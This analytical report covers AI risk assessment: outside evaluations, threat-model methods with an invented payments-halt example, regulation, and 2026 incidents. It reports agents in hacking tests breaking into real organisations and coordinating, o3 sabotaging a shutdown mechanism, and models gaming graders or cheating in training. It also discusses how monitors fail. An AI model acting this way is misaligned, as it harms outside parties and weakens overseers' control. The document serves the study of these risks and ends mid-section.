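Greater access has also made the evidence harder for outsiders to check. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed the company's claims for METR using only its internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but removed nothing. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators saw much more, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative, explaining that it could help other developers move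 faster. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk and describe much of what was missing, so readers at least know how far they are relying on METR's judgement.

Transluce has a similar right to explain how restrictions affected its conclusions. It will also give its full report to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board and use a shared standard, AEF-1, to document its working conditions. This would answer some of the questions that Feffer and colleagues raised about inconsistent practice. If evaluators also began by writing down the failures they expected, readers could see how many findings were surprises.

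### A failure that testers were not looking for

None of these efforts has publicly reported a kind of failure that nobody had named before. The work at OpenAI has barely begun, since Transluce's pilot was due to start only in early December. METR's November assessment at Anthropic measured the danger of AI speeding up its own development, which researchers had discussed for years.

The best-documented surprise came from a test of hacking skill in which the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) asked Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The testers had switched off the usual safeguards against hacking and deliberately left the model connected to the internet, which was their standard practice. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and did things that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An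 alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The test was meant to measure the model's abilities, but it also revealed something about how the model would behave. Because of this discovery, AISI no longer connects models to the internet as standard in these tests.

Anthropic had recorded related cases, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real companies' systems during tests built by an outside partner. Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but the tests had been misconfigured and were still connected. The failure involved a model, a false instruction and a faulty test, so inspecting the model alone could have missed it.

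Both cases had been partly foreseen. Researchers had long worried about agents that overstep their instructions, and Apollo cites earlier warnings that the most severe risks may arise before release. But the testers had not prepared for the possibility that their own tests would harm outsiders, much as suicide hijacking had been partly foreseen before 2001 but not prepared for.

Preparing material for outsiders exposed a gap in Anthropic's own investigation. The company first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that this search missed some transcripts, which staff discovered in August while gathering records to share with METR. The missed transcripts contained a fourth incident, the last of Anthropic's cases.

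Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, more than 3,000 times as many. Software flagged 9.2 million of them for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity. This is good evidence that Anthropic has few undiscovered cases of the same kind. But a model could misbehave in many ways without connecting to the internet, and the software would not have flagged those transcripts.

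## Threat models for AI failures that have never happened

Anthropic could search 481 million transcripts because its staff knew to look for agents that had reached the internet when they should not have. Before anyone can search for a failure that has never happened, somebody has to describe how it would happen. A threat model does this by tracing a harm from its source, through the barriers that fail, to the damage. Engineers were writing such accounts for nuclear reactors half a century ago, and AI companies now publish their own.

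### From a story to a chain of causes

A warning that AI agents could halt a country's payments is too vague to check. An analyst can turn it into a threat model by specifying six details.

| Element | In the payments story |
|---|---|
| Source of harm | A false warning of a cyberattack; nobody involved intends any harm |
| Capability needed | Agents can read security warnings, judge them and operate payment controls |
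| Access | Agents may stop outgoing payments without asking a person |
| Sequence | One supplier sends the warning to many firms, their agents stop payments, and each agent treats the other firms' halts as confirmation |
| Barriers that must fail | Agents doubt the warning, staff overrule them, firms restart quickly |
| Damage | People and businesses cannot pay each other for a day or more |

People can now dispute the entries one at a time. A bank whose AI agents need approval before they stop a payment can show that the scenario does not apply to it, and a sceptic has to say which entry is weak instead of dismissing the whole scenario as science fiction.

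### Fault trees, event trees and whole systems

Engineers usually draw the chain as a tree. A fault tree, like the one for the car that would not start, works backwards from the damage. Its branches meet at an "and" gate if every cause has to occur, and at an "or" gate if any one is enough. An event tree works forwards from a trigger and splits at each barrier into a branch where the barrier holds and one where it fails, so it ends in outcomes ranging from harmless to disastrous.

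The arithmetic is short. For events that must all happen, analysts multiply, as the port's planners did:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

For alternative routes to the same damage, if the routes are independent:

P(at least one) = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

If three independent routes to a failure have chances of 2%, 3% and 5%, the chance that at least one occurs is 9.7%. Their sum is 10%, so adding small probabilities is usually good enough. To get a yearly rate, analysts multiply the number of triggers a year by the chance that all the barriers fail.

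Barriers often fail together, as the cooling systems at Browns Ferry did. Analysts often correct for this by assuming that a fraction of failures, written β, hits both barriers at once. If each of two monitors misses 10% of an agent's harmful actions, and their misses are independent, both will miss 1%. But if a fifth of the misses have a shared cause, perhaps because both monitors run on the same model, both will miss 0.2 × 0.1 + (0.8 × 0.1)² = 2.6%.

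The American reactor study of 1975 used both kinds of tree. Its uncertainty ranges were too narrow, but it attributed much of the risk to small leaks and operators' mistakes, which regulators had neglected while concentrating on the sudden break of a large pipe. In January 1979 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission withdrew its endorsement of the study's summary. Two months later a stuck valve and confused operators caused a partial meltdown at Three Mile Island. The study had used its trees to identify roughly the right kind of accident beforehand, though its numbers were poor and the warning led to too few changes in time.

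Trees work best for failures in which something breaks. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, developed System-Theoretic Process Analysis for accidents in which every part may work as designed. Analysts list the losses they want to avoid, then draw who or what controls each process and what feedback the controller gets. For each control action, they ask whether harm could follow if the controller fails to take it, takes it when it should not, takes it at the wrong moment, or continues it for too long or too short a time. For example, stopping payments is right during a real attack, but it does harm if the alarm is false or the halt lasts too long. The method could also catch the shops' pricing agents that each obey the law but together keep prices high. It doesn't produce probabilities, so analysts who need them still have to use trees.

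### Halted payments in numbers

A hypothetical country produces $5 billion of goods and services a day. Twenty large firms handle most of its payments, and fifteen of them use security agents built on the same AI model. The estimate is for a halt at all fifteen that lasts more than a day. The figures are invented, but the width of each range reflects how much anyone could know.

| Step | Low | Middle | High | What the estimate could rest on |
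|---|---|---|---|---|
| A false warning reaches the fifteen firms | 0.1 a year | 0.3 a year | 1 a year | Data: records of suppliers' faulty warnings and updates |
| The agents believe it and try to stop payments | 2% | 10% | 50% | Expert judgement, helped by simulations |
| The agents at all fifteen firms can do so without approval | 5% | 20% | 80% | Expert judgement, until a regulator asks the firms |
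| Staff do not reverse the halt within an hour | 10% | 20% | 40% | Data: drills and past outages, mostly without AI agents |
| Restarting then takes more than a day | 1% | 10% | 100% | Nothing |
| All five steps | Once in 10 million years | Once in about 8,000 years | Once in about 6 years | |

The first row has the best evidence. In July 2024 a faulty update from CrowdStrike, a security company, crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, including many at banks, airlines and hospitals. The incident showed that one supplier's mistake can disrupt many organizations at once, although it did not involve a false warning.

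The fifteen agents in the second row are built on the same model and read the same warning, so they will tend to reach the same conclusion, and the chance that all of them believe the warning may be close to the chance that one does. The shared model is a common weak point, like the cables at Browns Ferry that a single fire damaged. A careless analyst might instead treat the agents as independent. If each had a 10% chance of believing the warning, the chance that all fifteen would believe it would then be one in a quadrillion, and the analyst would wrongly dismiss the scenario.

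Multiplying all the low figures, or all the high ones, assumes that every estimate errs in the same direction. If the errors are independent and each range has a 90% chance of containing the truth, the combined 90% range still spans a factor of a thousand, from roughly once in 250 years to once in 250,000. The errors are probably not independent, since a firm under pressure to cut costs may give its agents more freedom and keep fewer people to watch them.

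A halt of one to three days that cuts output by 10–50% would do between $0.5 billion and $7.5 billion of damage. With $2 billion as a middle figure, the expected loss is about $240,000 a year. With the high figure for every input, it is $1.2 billion a year, or 5,000 times as much, and that range is too wide for any finance ministry to set a budget from.

The table is more useful for identifying which gaps in knowledge matter most. Nobody knows how fifteen firms would restart together when each firm's agent is waiting for the others. The firms could rehearse a restart one weekend on copies of their systems. If the rehearsals showed that the chance of a restart taking more than a day was at most 5%, the high estimate would fall from once in six years to once in 125 years. Requiring a person to approve every halt would also help, but it would slow the response to a real attack, and the firms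 would need a second tree to judge whether the benefit outweighed the delay.

### Twelve published scenarios

Few published accounts of losing control of AI are detailed enough for this treatment. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of Apollo Research, reviewed 130 works by academics, think tanks and government agencies. They counted a passage as a scenario only if it explained in some detail how an AI system would bring about the outcome. Forty scenarios fitted at least one of four official definitions of loss of control. Only twelve described the outcome concretely enough for the researchers to estimate its cost.

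Definitions of loss of control differ. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI defines it as humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", while the definition in the International AI Safety Report requires that there be no clear path to regaining control. Read literally, only the EU definition covers a case in which a coding agent wiped a company's production database after being told to change nothing. Stix and colleagues doubted that the code's drafters meant to include anything so small.

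Stix and colleagues placed the twelve scenarios on a graph of severity (how many people an event harms, and how badly) against persistence (how hard it is to stop the harm once it has begun). They had no direct measure of either, so they used the same estimate of economic cost for both axes. The graph therefore has only one dimension, and a brief catastrophe and a slow one of equal cost would land on the same spot. They acknowledged that cost may not be the perfect measure and invited others to find a better one.

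Four of the twelve scenarios end in human extinction, which the review calls strict loss of control. The researchers noted that extinction may be overrepresented because it is so easy to price. The other eight are "bounded", meaning very costly but possible to contain. They involve engineered pandemics, damage to critical infrastructure, war, economic disruption, a cyberattack and the manipulation of people. Anything that costs less than $1.4 billion counts as a "deviation". That figure is the threshold American officials used in 2011 to decide which cyberattacks were national events, adjusted for inflation.

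None of the twelve scenarios falls below the line, and the least costly comes to about $30 billion. Stix and colleagues inferred that researchers do not use "loss of control" for small events, but researchers may also find catastrophes more interesting to write about than short, costly disruptions. The halted payments, at $2 billion, would count as bounded, yet they would cost only a fifteenth as much as the mildest published scenario. If failures grow gradually, the first serious one will probably be about that size, and hardly anyone has described such a failure concretely.

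The review gives no likelihoods, and its practical advice does not depend on them. Since researchers disagree about which abilities would let an AI escape control, it recommends limiting where companies use AI systems, what the systems can access and what they may do without permission. In the payments case, that means working on the third row of the table. The review also predicts that ordinary malfunctions will continue even if someone works out how to give AI the right goals, and a false alarm that stops payments would be one of these.

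### Adding numbers from tests and experts

SaferAI, a French nonprofit, has gone further in quantifying AI risk. In late 2025 its researchers published nine models of AI-assisted cyberattacks. They divided each attack into steps and asked experts how an AI's score on two hacking benchmarks would change the number of attackers, the frequency of attacks, the chance of success and the damage. They then combined the answers in simulations that show the uncertainty.

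An invented case shows why such threat models can give alarming results. A hundred criminal groups each make ten attempts a year, succeed 2% of the time and do $1 million of damage per success, for a total of $20 million a year. A better AI model draws in fifty more groups, doubles the number of attempts each group makes and raises the success rate to 3%. None of these changes sounds dramatic, but together they raise the total to 150 × 20 × 0.03 × $1 million, or $90 million a year.

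The method is weakest where it converts a benchmark score into a real-world success rate, because that step still depends on judgement. SaferAI used language models in place of some human experts. The method also suits cybercrime particularly well, because insurers and police have long records of it. No such record exists for an AI that undermines its own developer, so experts can infer much less from a test score.

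### A company's threat models and their reviewers

In February 2026 Anthropic set out four threat models: sabotage by its own AI, automated research that dangerously speeds up technology, and two kinds of chemical and biological weapons. It described the sabotage threat, AI's role in it, the possible size of the harm, its likelihood and the reasons for treating it as a priority. It defined the size of the harm as raising the chance of a later catastrophe by at least half, for example from 2% to 3%. It gave no number for likelihood, but said the harm would be very unlikely if people closely reviewed everything the models did, and "highly plausible" if models did the work of senior engineers with little oversight. The company rated the overall risk as very low but not negligible.

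By August the rating for misalignment, the broader category that replaced sabotage, had risen to low. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) traced eight pathways to disaster, such as a model that corrupts safety research, poisons the training data of its successors or copies itself to outside computers. The company then separately considered harm by any other pathway, which is the "all other problems" branch of the fault tree. It argues that this branch is small in about two pages under the heading "Threat modeling is sufficient". The argument seems to rest on the staff having thought hard and found nothing else important. Experienced mechanics made a similar judgement about a shortened fault tree for cars and were badly wrong.

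A barrier can also be missing without the knowledge of the people who draw the tree. In February Anthropic listed filters that block help with biological weapons among its protections. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* described a disclosure in the August report that the filters had not run on the contractors' chats from May 2025 to April 2026. The gap may have done no harm, since the contractors may have had no interest in weapons. But an analyst who estimated how often the filters miss a dangerous request would have left out the chance that they were switched off.

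In METR's October review of the misalignment case, Jurkovic and colleagues agreed, as their best guess, that the risk was low. They credited this mainly to the models not being capable enough to do catastrophic harm, and less to Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have revealed a higher risk if there had been one. After seeing examples that Anthropic withheld from the public, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than outsiders could tell.

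A year earlier, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) had accepted a low risk estimate partly for the same reason. Limited ability is a real barrier, but it weakens with every new model, and the reviews of Anthropic's threat model for automated research suggest how fast. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the February report did not adequately support its claim of very low risk. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models had been low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

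Ajeya Cotra, who studies AI risk, thinks it is premature to talk of auditing such reports. She writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that companies do not usually make structured claims that an outsider could verify or falsify, and that nobody has a settled way to measure whether an AI might try to undermine human control. A good result on an alignment test may mean only that training taught the model to do well on such tests. If a company's threat model were laid out like the payments table, too many of its rows would depend on judgement that outsiders cannot inspect.

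### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, meaning risks large enough to affect the European market as a whole. They can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice. Companies that sign it must always consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; offensive hacking; and harmful manipulation. They must also follow a structured process to identify other systemic risks to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society, and write scenarios for every risk they identify. Their model tests must include an open-ended search for unexpected behaviour.

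This duty to look beyond a fixed list is closer to routine imagination than anything the 9/11 Commission obtained from Congress. But the code cannot specify how hard a company must look for new risks, and the company makes the first judgement about whether a new risk is systemic. If a company thought of halted payments but decided that the effect on the European market would be small, it would not have to write the scenario.

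California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework that explains how they assess and manage catastrophic risk. The law defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

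The halted payments could cost $2 billion and still fall outside that definition, because the agents commit no crime, use only the permissions they have and stop when somebody switches them off. California does not require companies to study this possibility. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, has much the same gap because legislators amended it to follow California's law closely. But it places its new AI office inside the Department of Financial Services, which also supervises banks.

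Bank regulators may be more likely than AI regulators to find this failure. Since January 2025 the EU has required financial firms to examine how much they depend on a few technology suppliers, which could reveal that fifteen firms rely on one model. But these rules apply to the firms that use the agents, and a developer with customers in many industries is better placed to see that they are all about to make the same mistake.

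### The case against speculation

Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, think speculative threat models have already done damage. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), they argue that companies and AI safety groups use talk of existential risk and an arms race with China to set aside safety standards that engineers established during the Cold War. They say terms such as "red-teaming" and "safety case" are then used with much weaker meanings, and the armed forces adopt systems that the older standards would have ruled out.

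Their model of good practice is Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who helped found risk analysis. Starr thought that in a democracy engineers should only measure the risk, and society should decide how much is acceptable before anyone declares a technology safe. For nuclear power he proposed an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people, comparable to the risks of ordinary life, and a design target of a hundredth of the risk from natural hazards.

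The case for having a regulator set the risk limit is hard to answer. Anthropic concluded in February that its work passed "a societal cost-benefit test", but the company had measured the risk, chosen the test and judged the result itself. A regulator could set a limit in advance, even while the estimates are poor, and a company that could not show it was below the limit would have to wait.

Khlaaf and Myers West's complaint about speculation is less convincing. Starr's profession also analysed disasters that had never happened. Four years before Three Mile Island, the reactor study described how small leaks could end in meltdowns. Khlaaf and Myers West are right that some people cite existential risk as a reason to build faster, but others cite it as a reason to slow down, so fear of existential risk does not in itself lead to lower standards.

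In a 2024 essay, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that estimates of the chance of extinction from AI are too unreliable to guide policy. A forecaster can justify a probability from past frequencies, a well-tested theory or personal judgement. Extinction by AI has no past frequency and no such theory, and the event is so rare that nobody can check a forecaster's judgement of it. The bottom row of the payments table has the same problem. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor prefer measures that make society more resilient whichever forecast is right. The restart rehearsal is one such measure, since it would help after any large outage. A ban on a class of models, however, could not be defended with an estimate that might be wrong by a factor of a thousand.

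People who write threat models reply that waiting for a precedent repeats the mistake made before the 9/11 attacks. This is a good reply to anyone who refuses to analyse a danger until it has happened, but the invasion of Iraq showed that it is a poor argument for drastic action. Analysis takes few resources, as do most of the precautions in the payments case.

A harder case is a failure so severe that nobody gets a second chance to prepare. Whether governments can safely wait for better evidence then depends on whether smaller failures would come first. Narayanan and Kapoor's preference for adapting as evidence arrives makes most sense if smaller failures would come first. Anthropic relied on a similar premise in February, when it judged it very unlikely that a model at the current frontier would hide dangerous goals without earlier, lesser failures revealing the danger. Stix and colleagues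 are less sure. They think some minor incidents may be "canaries in the coal mine", but warn that control could also be lost so gradually that nobody can say when it happened.

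## From imagined scenario to warning sign to decision

Before September 11, several officials imagined an aircraft being used as a weapon, but the government did not take the last three of the four steps the Commission later proposed: choosing indicators of such an attack, collecting intelligence on them and preparing a defence. For AI, private companies do most of this work, because the systems run on their computers and their staff see the records first. Events in the summer of 2026 tested how well the companies do it.

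The main cases are the intrusion by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face in July and four intrusions that Anthropic found in its own records. In each case, agents being tested on their hacking skills entered outside organisations' systems. Nobody had told the agents to attack real targets, and the known damage was limited.

### What people had written beforehand

Researchers had described this kind of event in general terms. In April and June 2025, the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, ran two crisis exercises about a loss of control at a leading AI company. According to the institute's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026), the exercises showed that monitoring lagged well behind what the models could do.

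In February 2026 the institute also published *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026), which names seven indicators. One is "unauthorized resource acquisition", which means that an AI system obtains access, money or human help beyond what people have allowed it. Under manipulation, the paper mentions systems that coordinate with other AI systems to gain access. Within months OpenAI's agents did both. Agents that were supposed to work separately began exchanging messages and helping each other. In this respect the institute did better than the FAA's analysts, who had named suicide hijacking in 1999 but listed no signs of it.

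According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company had also described the relevant faults in earlier reports on its models. One was motivated reasoning, which in these cases meant a model may have explained away evidence that its targets were real. The other was a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

The companies had not taken seriously enough the possibility that this would happen during hacking tests. OpenAI monitored many of its training runs and most of its internal programming agents, but not these tests. Anthropic mostly reviewed a sample of test records afterward. The tests may have seemed unlikely to hurt anyone because their targets are fictional. But that is true only while a test is sealed off from the outside world, and hacking tests reward the persistence that helps an agent find a way out.

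### How long detection took

| Case | When it happened | Earliest sign that staff saw | When the company understood it | What led to the discovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face | From about July 10, 2026 | Late May | July 20 | A security alert on July 19 |
| Anthropic's first three cases | From April 2026 | None reported | July 24 | A review that followed OpenAI's disclosure |
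| Anthropic's fourth case | January 2026 | None reported | August at the earliest | Staff were gathering records for METR |

OpenAI had warning signs in time to act on them. In late May an internal team noticed agents using the internet when they were not allowed to. On June 27 a security tool raised an alert, and the staff on call decided the test did not need to stop, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). In early July the agents' activity disabled an internal service. The security team rebuilt it, but the leaders handling the problem did not know the significance of what colleagues had seen in May, as OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges. The tests resumed, and within days the agents had broken into Hugging Face's systems.

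Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and announced it on July 16, four days before OpenAI realised that its own agents were responsible. Somebody had named the indicator and somebody else had observed it, but no rule connected the observation to a decision. The staff on call had to judge whether the behaviour was strange enough to stop the work, in a hacking test where everyone expects some strange behaviour. The 9/11 Commission found much the same gap between agencies as existed here between teams in one company.

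Anthropic's cases are more worrying as a test of detection, because nobody seems to have noticed anything for months. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the two affected organisations that the company could reach at first had not detected the intrusions either. Anthropic began its search on July 23, two days after OpenAI's disclosure. Staff now knew what to look for, and they had identified three cases by the next day, though the search missed the oldest case, which Anthropic dated to January. If OpenAI had kept quiet, Anthropic might have found its own cases much later.

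Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, pointed out in CNAS's *Washington Can’t Afford to Ignore AI’s Warning Shot* (2026) that companies have less reason to disclose an incident that stays inside their own systems than one that reaches outsiders. The public record therefore probably underrepresents internal incidents, although they would give earlier warning.

The steps worked in one such case in February 2026. While training a model called Mythos Preview, Anthropic's staff noticed it writing notes to "the reviewer" in tasks that had no reviewer. The notes were odd and harmless in themselves, but staff took them as a sign that the model was learning to please whoever graded it. They changed the tasks and had to discard only three days of training.

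### What changed afterwards

OpenAI paused some training on its latest models and kept its largest planned run on hold through late August. It now requires automated monitoring of written reasoning in all training and tests where models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. It estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face. This is encouraging, but OpenAI had the benefit of hindsight when it improved the monitor it used to review the incident, and an alert in June had already failed to stop the test.

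The new rule for severe alerts may therefore matter more. If responders cannot show within 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI now expects them to pause the activity. In June, the work continued unless somebody found a good reason to stop it.

How long such a rule lasts will depend on false alarms. Suppose a company gets 100 severe alerts a year, 95 of them false, and staff can clear 80% of the false ones in time. They will then pause work 24 times, and 19 of those pauses will be unnecessary. That is tolerable if each pause lasts an afternoon, but hard to sustain if each delays training by a week. At Anthropic, reviewers sometimes rejected correct warnings about faulty training tasks as false positives, and the tasks stayed in use longer than they should have.

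Anthropic stopped its hacking tests on the day it found the first suspicious records. Before resuming them, it added software that blocks an agent's attempt to leave the test, ends the task and alerts a person. It asked outside testers to check before every test that the environment has no internet connection, and to make sure that each task has a solution, because agents look for other routes when a task has none. It also asked them to state limits as instructions, because "you should not access the internet" still applies if somebody has left a connection open, while "you do not have internet access" may mislead the agent.

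These precautions are sensible, but the companies chose them after the failure, and these measures mostly guard against a repeat of it, much as airlines strengthened cockpit doors after September 11.

### Indicators that have already appeared

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues borrowed their method from Cold War intelligence. They distinguish an indicator, which is something to watch for, from an indication, which is evidence that it has happened. Their indicators are unauthorised resource acquisition, manipulation, scheming, deception, self-preservation, pursuit of a goal the system learned wrongly in training, and gradual drift away from safe behaviour.

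By their own account, all seven had already appeared when they published the list. That supports their claim that the subject is no longer science fiction, but it makes the list less useful as an alarm. Their evidence is also very uneven. It includes a laboratory experiment in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a mechanism for shutting it down in 79 of 100 trials, and research that found security flaws in about 12% of AI-written code files. Those flaws are a real problem, but human programmers also write insecure code, and that isn't considered a loss of control.

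An indicator is informative if it appears much more often before a disaster than at other times. Suppose an official thinks there is a 5% chance that a company is heading for a serious loss of control. If agents exceed their permissions at 90% of companies heading for one and at 60% of the others, seeing this raises the official's estimate to only about 7%. If agents copy themselves to outside computers at 20% of companies heading for a loss of control and at 1% of the others, seeing that raises the estimate to about 51%. But this rarer sign would be absent at four out of five companies heading for a loss of control. The official therefore needs both kinds of sign, and needs to know how often the common one occurs, not just whether it has occurred.

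The institute's scale of warning levels is also hard to apply. It runs from 0 (normal operation) to 5 (control has failed and harm is spreading). Level 2 covers isolated incidents in real use, or several research findings that point to the same indicator. Level 3 includes two or more indicators in the same system, and Level 4's criteria include three or more in a single case.

In August the institute rated the summer's incidents Level 2. But it had found three indicators together in the UK AI Security Institute's hacking test, in which an agent tried to deceive a stranger, and unauthorised resource acquisition at both OpenAI and Anthropic. Read literally, its own scale points to at least Level 3. The agents were being tested and caused little harm, which are reasons for a lower rating. Still, a minister could not rely on a scale this flexible to trigger a response, and the February paper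 does not say what anyone should do at each level. It does acknowledge that by Level 4 the systems may already be in wide use and may act faster than people can.

The institute's August analysis contains more practical warning signs. In every incident, the testers had switched off some safeguards, nobody was monitoring the agents as they worked, and the agents had some route to the internet. An inspector could have checked for all three conditions before any agent misbehaved. Most tests that met them were presumably harmless, as most flying lessons were in 2001, but the conditions are easy to fix, so a false alarm wastes little effort.

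Cheating during training may be an even earlier sign. OpenAI later found that unauthorised communication and attempts to get around the limits of a task had become more common during one of the training runs behind the model mainly responsible. Anthropic tested the link by training a model on 80 real tasks that allowed cheating. In simulations, this model attacked outside systems, while the same model without this training behaved much less badly. The experiment supports the idea that rewarded cheating can lead to dangerous behaviour, but it does not show how much cheating should worry a company.

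RAND pointed out many of the gaps on July 30, 2025, exactly a year before Anthropic disclosed its first three cases. In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) warned that developers and governments had not agreed on the best warning signs, that detection relied largely on the developers themselves, and that no clear threshold existed for starting an emergency response.

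RAND's remedies include a shared definition of loss of control, rehearsed escalation procedures, protected channels for employees who want to report a danger, and ways to contain a system quickly. RAND also suggested that governments consider requiring companies to report incidents. OpenAI's experience closely fits the diagnosis. But RAND's twelve main recommendations leave others to choose the threshold, and the officials who took part in its 2026 European exercises still did not have one.

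### DeepSeek and the surprise that was in print

Public information can also fail to reach decision-makers. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that could compete with leading American ones. Langan Riekhof and Lin (2026) write in *Anticipating and Navigating Strategic Technological Surprise* that the release shocked American policymakers but not most AI researchers, who could follow China's progress in scientific papers, patents and commercial activity. They blame the surprise on too little contact between officials and researchers.

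A document from before the event partly supports them. In December 2024 Zelikow and colleagues described R1 and another new Chinese model as impressive, and called American beliefs about a large lead in AI too complacent. The paper shows that the warning was available in Washington policy circles a month before R1's full release, but not that most researchers expected R1 to do so well.

Langan Riekhof and Lin also call the episode a failure of imagination. American export controls had limited China's access to the most advanced chips, and outside observers assumed this would hold back Chinese models. But Chinese engineers wrote software that got more out of the hardware they had. This failure needs a different remedy from a lack of contact. An official who met researchers every month would have heard about R1 sooner, but might have kept the assumption about chips unless somebody challenged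 it.

### Three proposals for a standing function

In Oman Observer's *Warning lights on AI are blinking again* (2026), Jen Easterly, who led the federal cybersecurity agency CISA from 2021 to 2025, compares the recent incidents to the warnings of 2001. She wants the government to convene a weekly AI risks council, where technical leaders from the AI companies and senior intelligence and security officials would review incidents, near misses and new capabilities, including those of Chinese models. They would ask what "the most dangerous plausible story" behind these signs might be, and how the government should act if it proved true.

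In 2024, Philip Zelikow, who was the 9/11 Commission's executive director, and his co-authors proposed that governments give one or more institutions lead responsibility for evaluating the gravest threats from AI, including loss of control. Langan Riekhof and Lin want a permanent devil's advocate among policymakers, because existing contrarian units mostly challenge intelligence analysts.

| | Easterly's council | The institution of Zelikow and colleagues | The devil's advocate of Langan Riekhof and Lin |
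|---|---|---|---|
| Independence | Weak, because the companies under discussion have seats | Fairly strong, with its own evaluators at arm's length from regulators | Uncertain, because the advocate works for the people he or she challenges |
| Technical access | Good, if companies share what they know | Best, because evaluators work inside companies and with the most advanced models | Not specified |
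| Frequency | Weekly | Continuous work, with no set schedule for warnings | Not specified |
| Authority to act | Strong, through one White House official | Guides countermeasures but leaves the main choices to governments | Can force a discussion and perhaps a contingency plan |
| Safeguards against crying wolf | Evidence for and against each scenario, but no scoring | Evaluators can test a feared capability | None specified |

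Easterly's proposal deals best with the final step, the decision. A weekly classified assessment would go to a single senior official, who could order government tests, convene an emergency response or take the matter to the president. Clarke's Learjet exercise had no such official to act on it. The assessment would list the plausible scenarios, the evidence for and against each, the gaps in knowledge and the steps that would reduce the risk. Easterly thinks this needs no new agency or law, and points to a CISA programme in which rival companies already shared information about threats.

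But the council could discuss only what companies had noticed and chosen to raise. In June 2026 OpenAI's representative might not have known about the agents' behaviour, since news of it had not reached the company's security leaders. Company representatives also have an interest in discussing a competitor's model or a Chinese one rather than their own.

The question encourages false alarms, because a council that looks for the most dangerous plausible story every week will produce 52 a year. Easterly accepts that not every warning justifies drastic action, but the article's historical examples, including the *Challenger* explosion and the Fukushima meltdown, all involve warnings that came true. The council could guard against false alarms by also writing down the most likely innocent explanation, giving both explanations a probability, and checking a few months later which was right. Members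 could track their accuracy while keeping the assessments secret.

Zelikow and colleagues cover the middle steps more fully. The evaluators they propose would work with dangerous models, and sometimes develop them, to learn what signs would show that an enemy was doing the same. Intelligence collectors would then look for those signs, and finding them would trigger a warning. The method is better suited to detecting a hostile government's work than an accident at an American company, where the signs are in the company's own records. But evaluators who worked inside the companies could look for those too.

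Zelikow told the Hoover Institution that his group did not know whether the people who fear rogue AI are right, and that this is why governments should evaluate the threat. Starting from that uncertainty suits an institution that has to avoid false alarms, because the institution could do its job well by finding that a danger is small. Its staff would still have some incentive to find large dangers, since frightening results help to justify a budget.

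Another difficulty is that the summer's incidents happened while people were testing dangerous abilities with safeguards reduced, and the proposed institution would do a great deal of such testing. Zelikow and colleagues partly anticipated this, writing that governments would have to regulate the safety of the evaluations themselves, as they do for research on the most dangerous pathogens.

Langan Riekhof and Lin give far less detail. Their models for the devil's advocate include the Catholic Church's procedure for making saints and the "tenth man" in the zombie film *World War Z*, who has to argue the opposite when everyone else agrees. Putting the contrarian among policymakers makes sense because one of them would have to answer Philip Mudd's question about what he was supposed to do with a Red Cell paper. However, the experiments on assigned dissent suggest that colleagues would learn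 to discount the role, and an advocate without technical staff could not tell a serious sign from a trivial one.

Their proposal on accountability is more original. They want people reviewing a surprise to ask why decision-makers ignored warnings, why nobody made contingency plans and what harm the inaction caused. Reviews that look only at intelligence failures let policymakers escape blame. But a review that begins with a disaster will find mostly warnings that were right. Officials who expect such a review may protect themselves by acting on too many warnings. Reviewers could correct for this by also examining a random sample of ignored warnings, including warnings of events that never happened.

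### What governments have adopted

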